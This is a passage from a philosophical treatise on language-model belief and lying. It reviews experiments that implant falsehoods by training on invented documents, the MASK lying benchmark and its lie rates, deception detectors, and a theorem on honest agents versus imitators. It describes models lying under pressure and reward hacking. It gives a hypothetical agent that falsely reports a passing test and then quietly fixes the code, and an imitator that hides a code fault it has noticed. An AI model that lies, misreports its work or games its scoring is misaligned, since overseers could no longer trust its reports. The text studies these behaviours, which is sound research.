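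Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that success at a task is only provisional evidence of an ability, because a system can succeed by exploiting superficial patterns. Failure can also mislead if something unrelated to the ability interferes. Testing models on new kinds of decision makes superficial success less likely, since a pattern that works for stated thresholds may not work for bets. The remaining worry for a dispositionalist is that the models' dispositions may be narrower than the tests suggest. She can answer it with more varied tests, without first finding out how the models work.

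A representationalist wants to know what produces the pattern. Because the prompts asked for reasoning first, a model might write that a patient has about a 15 per cent chance of disease, compare this with the threshold of 10 per cent, and recommend screening. The written estimate would be a representation that guides the decision, much like a sentence in a Smallville agent's file. But the model writes a new estimate each time, and something has to make those estimates agree from one prompt to the next. It could be a stored assessment of how age and blood pressure affect the risk, or many separate habits that happen to give similar results. Smolin and Wilder leave this open and suggest that their method identifies the behaviour an inner mechanism would have to explain. To find such a mechanism, researchers would have to edit the model's internal states, as was done with the Othello network's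 board, and see whether its estimate, recommendation and bet all changed together.

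## A language model taught a falsehood: what it takes to believe, and to lie

Smolin and Wilder studied beliefs that language models had formed in ordinary training. Other researchers have tried to give a model a false belief they chose themselves, which makes it easier to tell where its answers come from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 falsehoods, then looked for signs of belief in the models' behaviour and internal activity. Dispositionalists and representationalists can therefore apply their criteria to the same system.

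### Forty thousand documents about one falsehood

One of the falsehoods was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when they use about 350°F. To teach it, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world where it was true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences. A language model then generated ideas for documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a tag at the start of each invented document. Without the tag and the web pages, Llama tended to bring up the falsehood when nobody had asked about it.

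They compared this method with two others. One was to state the falsehood in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had written to be as convincing as possible. The other was to edit the model's weights directly to change the link between two items, such as baking a cake and a temperature.

### Using a falsehood and defending it

A model might learn to repeat a sentence about cakes without being able to use it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore set tasks where the falsehood mattered only indirectly. They asked the models for code to run a smart oven, for safety rules for a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Another model judged whether each response fitted the falsehood or the truth. Both the trained models and the prompted ones usually relied on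 the falsehood, unless it was wildly implausible, but the models with edited weights mostly did not. A model taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but they used the falsehood much less in related tasks. An examiner who asked only direct questions would have missed this difference.

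Slocum and colleagues next tested whether the models would keep asserting a falsehood when challenged. In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers taught a model that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. They then warned the model that its recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles, but it still said that the amendment had passed. Given the same warning, a model that had only read the falsehood in its prompt said that voters had rejected the amendment. When another model pointed out apparent contradictions in the trained model's story during a debate, the trained model defended the story by citing high turnout in rural counties. Across the 24 falsehoods, prompted models often abandoned the false claim, while trained models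 did so mainly when the claim was among the least plausible.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering, and it changed its position at most 10 per cent of the time. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

The trained models did change their answers when a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original model was about as easy to mislead with search results that supported the falsehood, so the trained models' beliefs weren't necessarily weak. A believer should also be open to good evidence, so changing an answer because of it doesn't count against belief the way changing an answer because of a bare instruction does.

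A more troubling result came when the researchers put a notice at the top of each document saying that someone had invented it to make language models believe something false. Models trained on these documents believed the more plausible falsehoods as firmly as before, although a model could easily tell, when asked, that the documents were unreliable. Anyone who thinks that beliefs must be sensitive to evidence will count this against the claim that the models have beliefs. But people can believe a rumour from a newspaper they know to be unreliable, so the result may only show that models form beliefs badly.

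Two results suggest that the models taught a falsehood were not just pretending. When the researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a falsehood was true, it went back to the truth once they removed the instructions. When they described situations in which a wrong answer would do real harm, a model told to pretend gave up the falsehood far more often than a model taught the falsehood did, at least for moderately plausible falsehoods. By keeping to the falsehood when harm was at stake, the models taught it did something close to betting on it.

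### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues then used probes to read the models' internal activity. They trained the first probes on true and false statements of general knowledge and applied them to statements about the 24 topics. For both prompted and trained models, the probes usually classified the falsehood as true and the fact as false. The main exceptions were again the least plausible falsehoods.

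The researchers also trained a second, stricter kind of probe to detect any consistent difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements. They taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 falsehoods and 20 truths, and added 20 topics on which it had no special training. They trained each probe on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because the model had learned the 20 implanted truths from invented documents too, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising what the model had learned that way.

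| Kind of falsehood | Example | Trained model's behaviour | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's ordinary training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held firm | Missed them all |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held firm | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held firm | Generally caught them |
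| Obvious errors | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way | Generally caught them |

The result in the first row is less impressive because the original model already tended to favour these falsehoods. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so it seemed more likely that these events had not happened. In general, the probability the original model gave a falsehood accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how well training instilled it. Plausible falsehoods needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while obvious errors benefited from more.

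### When behaviour and activity disagree

The two criteria agree at the extremes. A model that has learned a plausible falsehood about recent events uses it and defends it, and even the stricter probe cannot distinguish it from the truth. When the falsehood is an obvious error, the model's behaviour is fragile and the probe can distinguish the error from the truth.

The probes and the behavioral tests give different results for the prompted models, whose activity resembles belief on the first kind of probe but whose answers often change under challenge. The results also differ for the claim about Roman concrete, where the trained model mostly behaves like a believer but the stricter probe still picks out the claim as false. A dispositionalist will say that the trained model believes this claim, or comes close, and that the prompted models lack some of the stability she expects of a believer.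 An interpretationist will probably agree, since we can predict most of what the trained model does by supposing that it has this belief.

The stricter probe shows only that the trained model's activity differs between ordinary truths and this falsehood about concrete. A representationalist might conclude that the model secretly knows the truth, but Slocum and colleagues warn that such a difference need not mean disbelief. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and one probe the researchers examined relied partly on signs of how normal a statement was. A brain scan might similarly distinguish what a woman learned at school from something astonishing she heard at a party, though she believes both.

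The same probe also relied on activity associated with hypothetical scenarios, which would be more worrying if that activity affected the model's behavior. To find out, researchers would have to run an experiment like the one on the Othello network, suppressing the activity to see whether the model defended its claim more firmly. Until someone does this, the concrete case isn't an example of a system that behaves like a believer without the inner state that representationalists require. Hunter's positional account gives probes no special authority, at least in the case of people.

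The falsehood about gravity raises a different problem, because the model's behaviour is inconsistent. It used the false law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would presumably call this an in-between case, like Geraldine's belief about her son. A representationalist who thinks that people keep conflicting beliefs in separate stores could say that the training added a new belief without removing the old one. For an interpretationist, neither belief alone predicts the model's behaviour well, but the description "it relies on the false law unless someone asks it to look for errors" does.

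In *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, Lucassen suggests that this is the usual situation. On this view, language models have a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. A dispositionalist could reply that people's beliefs are also collections of tendencies, though usually better organised ones.

Later work gives further reason to test many tendencies. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes how to train models to accept whatever facts a prompt supplies. This training worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave way when someone argued with them over several turns. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the tests from *Believe It or Not* to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Training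 a model to reward hack can make it misbehave in other ways too, and the implanted belief did not prevent that. A belief can therefore affect what a model says about a subject without having the effects on its later training that researchers hoped for.

### Being wrong and lying

The model that says the Kansas amendment passed is wrong, but it isn't lying if it believes what it says. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish lying from being wrong. They define lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intention that someone else will accept it as true. They object that many supposed tests of honesty only check whether a model's answers are correct, so a model can improve its score just by learning more.

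Ren and colleagues compare what a model says with and without a reason to lie. Suppose a model has to write a press release for a campaign that would benefit from a false figure for poverty in the United States. To find out what the model believes, they ask it the same neutral question about the figure three times in separate conversations. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another model identifies the answer each response commits to. If the neutral answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief and compares them with the press release. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, the benchmark records no belief and doesn't count the press release as a lie.

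The 1,500 examples put models under several kinds of pressure. In March 2025, the proportion of lies among ten well-known models, all now old, ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power answered the neutral questions more accurately but were, if anything, less honest. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, after it had responded under pressure, whether what it had said was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification 83.6 per cent of the time.

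This is a narrow dispositional test of belief, because it covers only what a model says when nothing is pushing it to say something else, not what the model does. It also doesn't check whether the model intends to mislead anyone. Ren and colleagues tried to build in that intention by choosing situations in which somebody would plausibly be misled, but a model may not interpret those situations as they did.

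### A guard underneath the White House

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from MASK. In the prompt, the model has the role of a secret service agent guarding classified documents underneath the White House, and there has been an incident nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its response, "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", and then assured the President that the documents were secure.

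MASK counts this as a lie, but it looks more like fiction. An actor who says on stage that the documents are safe isn't lying, because the audience knows he is acting. Smith and colleagues found that the larger and newer models they tested judged most of MASK's prompts much less likely to come from real use than a set of prompts taken from real use. When they asked Gemini who had probably written the MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If it thought so while playing the guard, it wasn't trying to deceive a real President. But being asked about a prompt may make a model suspicious, so these answers don't show what it thought beforehand.

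The guard case exposes another gap in the benchmark. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which lists MASK's six types of prompt, notes that this type comes with no questions about belief, because the prompt already supplies the facts. Leaving those questions out assumes that a model believes what is in its prompt. That assumption isn't safe, because Slocum and colleagues' prompted models often abandoned the claims in their prompts.

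The opposite assumption, that a model keeps its beliefs regardless of the prompt, isn't safe either. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. If Gemini then said it was Qwen, a test that compared this answer with its usual one would count it as a lie. But it was very hard to get Gemini to give up its new identity. When it was playing characters from MASK, it almost always admitted to being Gemini as soon as someone told it to stop role-playing. It also held the new identity less firmly when it was told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues therefore think that the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself.

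This is reasonable evidence of a difference between playing a part and changing one's mind. A sceptic could say that Gemini just followed the instruction "You are Qwen" more literally than "Pretend you are Qwen". To answer this objection, we would need to know whether Gemini also reasoned as if it were Qwen in tasks that didn't mention its name, such as estimating when its training data ended. Slocum and colleagues made a similar check when they looked at what their models did with ovens.

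Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This interpretationist definition comes from Dennett. They add that a representation of the fact would perhaps be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary. The claim about sufficiency concedes too much, since even representationalists don't think that just any representation is enough for belief.

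Their definition also explains why it is hard to catch a model lying. If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. We can be fairly confident that a hungry dog wants food, but we are often unsure what a language model's goals are. In conversation, a model also acts only by saying things, so we can't catch it acting against its words. Asking it what it believes doesn't help if it is keeping up a lie, because it will lie about that too. We would then have to rely on what it says in other conversations, where its beliefs may be different.

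Agents that edit files and order supplies give us more evidence of what they believe. If one reports that a test passed and then quietly repairs the code that the test covers, its actions are evidence against its report. A researcher could also try to implant a belief so that she knows in advance what the model believes, but she would need the same kinds of test to check that the implanting worked. If she also trains the model to hide the belief, she loses much of the evidence. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that show in other ways. For example, a model that thinks a user is a woman may write to her differently even if it won't say why.

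### Definitions that leave the deceiver's belief out

A definition of deception need not mention what the deceiver believes. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. On this definition, the model that is wrong about Kansas could be sincere and still deceive people, if it kept repeating its story to win their approval. The definition may cover what a regulator cares about, since sincere errors can do as much harm as lies, but it doesn't capture what is wrong with a liar.

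Smith and colleagues distinguish simple from calculated deception because a detector that works on the first may fail on the second. A stick insect fools birds by its shape, and a dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. We could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by seeing whether it stops whining when its owner looks sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the stick insect or the dog, since it need not have any view about what Alice will believe.

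"Honesty Is the Best Policy", a 2023 paper by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines a deceiver as an agent that intentionally causes someone to believe a falsehood that the agent does not itself believe. It defines belief by behaviour so that the definition can apply to machines. Roughly, an agent believes something if it acts as it would if it had observed that it was true, provided that observing the opposite would make it act differently. The model that sets a smart oven to 450°F meets this condition if it would have chosen the same temperature after reading it in a reliable manual, and a lower one after reading 350°F. But a model that never steps out of its role as a guard also acts as if it had observed that it was a guard, so the definition must be supplemented with tests like the instruction to stop role-playing.

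### An honest agent and its double

Ward is also one of the two lead authors of a more recent proof about honesty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether developers can train an agent to report what it believes about things they can't check for themselves. Here the agent's beliefs are a model of the causes and probabilities in its environment. If *o* is what the agent observes, then *y* is an honest answer to a question about Y when

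Pr(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(Y = *y*′ | *o*) for every other possible answer *y*′,

with the probabilities taken from the agent's own model. An answer is truthful if Y really is *y*. A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman and wrongly calls a player offside is honest but not truthful.

The definition treats every question as a request for a best guess. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of sunshine, 35 per cent of rain and 25 per cent of fog. Under the definition, its honest answer is "sunshine", even though it thinks it probably isn't sunny. This is fine for a quiz, but a person who told others it was sunny when she was only 40 per cent confident would mislead them.

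Friedl and colleagues first prove that, in suitable environments, an agent will have correct best guesses if it is capable enough and observes enough to work out the answer. For such an agent, being honest is the same as being truthful, so it makes sense for developers to reward true answers. Problems arise when developers can't tell which answers are true.

In one of their examples, an engineer trains an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct. If she judges every piece in training accurately, the result could be an agent that says what it believes about the code, or one that says what it predicts the engineer would say. Both give the same answers throughout training and receive the same rewards. Later, somebody submits code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first agent reports the fault, while the second recognises it but says the code is correct, as the engineer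 would.

The impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose the rewards follow the evaluator's best guesses, which are always right in training but sometimes wrong elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the imitator instead of the honest agent. The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them. Every agent that is fully capable by the standard of those rewards will then be an imitator, because the rewards favour imitation.

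These results depend on several assumptions:

- The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes.
- Questions concern only the values of those variables, so the developers can't ask, for example, what causes what.
- In the results that link capability to accurate beliefs, the agent's answer affects nothing in its environment except its reward.

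The first assumption makes the developers' task easier, since an honest answer would be even harder to define for an agent whose concepts didn't match theirs. The main theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how often. A real training method might favour honest agents for some reason unrelated to their rewards, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn.

The theorem is compatible with beliefs being just dispositions. The honest agent and the imitator have different dispositions, since they would say different things about the code with the subtle fault. They may also differ in what they would do with it, for instance if each had to decide whether to run it on a machine it depended on. The theorem implies that no one can be certain of this difference from behaviour in training alone. The engineer could plant faults that she would otherwise have missed and reward the agent for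 reporting them, but an imitator might still survive training if her judgement went wrong in a way she hadn't tested.

Friedl and colleagues suggest including information about the agent's internal states in the feedback, which would give representationalists a practical role even if dispositionalists are right about what belief is. This only works if the agent's states reveal faults that its answers don't, and Smith and colleagues point out that the states might not. In a machine like Block's, which looks up its answers in a table, there may be nothing inside that distinguishes the lies from the other entries. A real model can't work that way, but it might mislead people without having an explicit rule to do so, just as Dennett's chess program brings its queen out early without an explicit rule for it.
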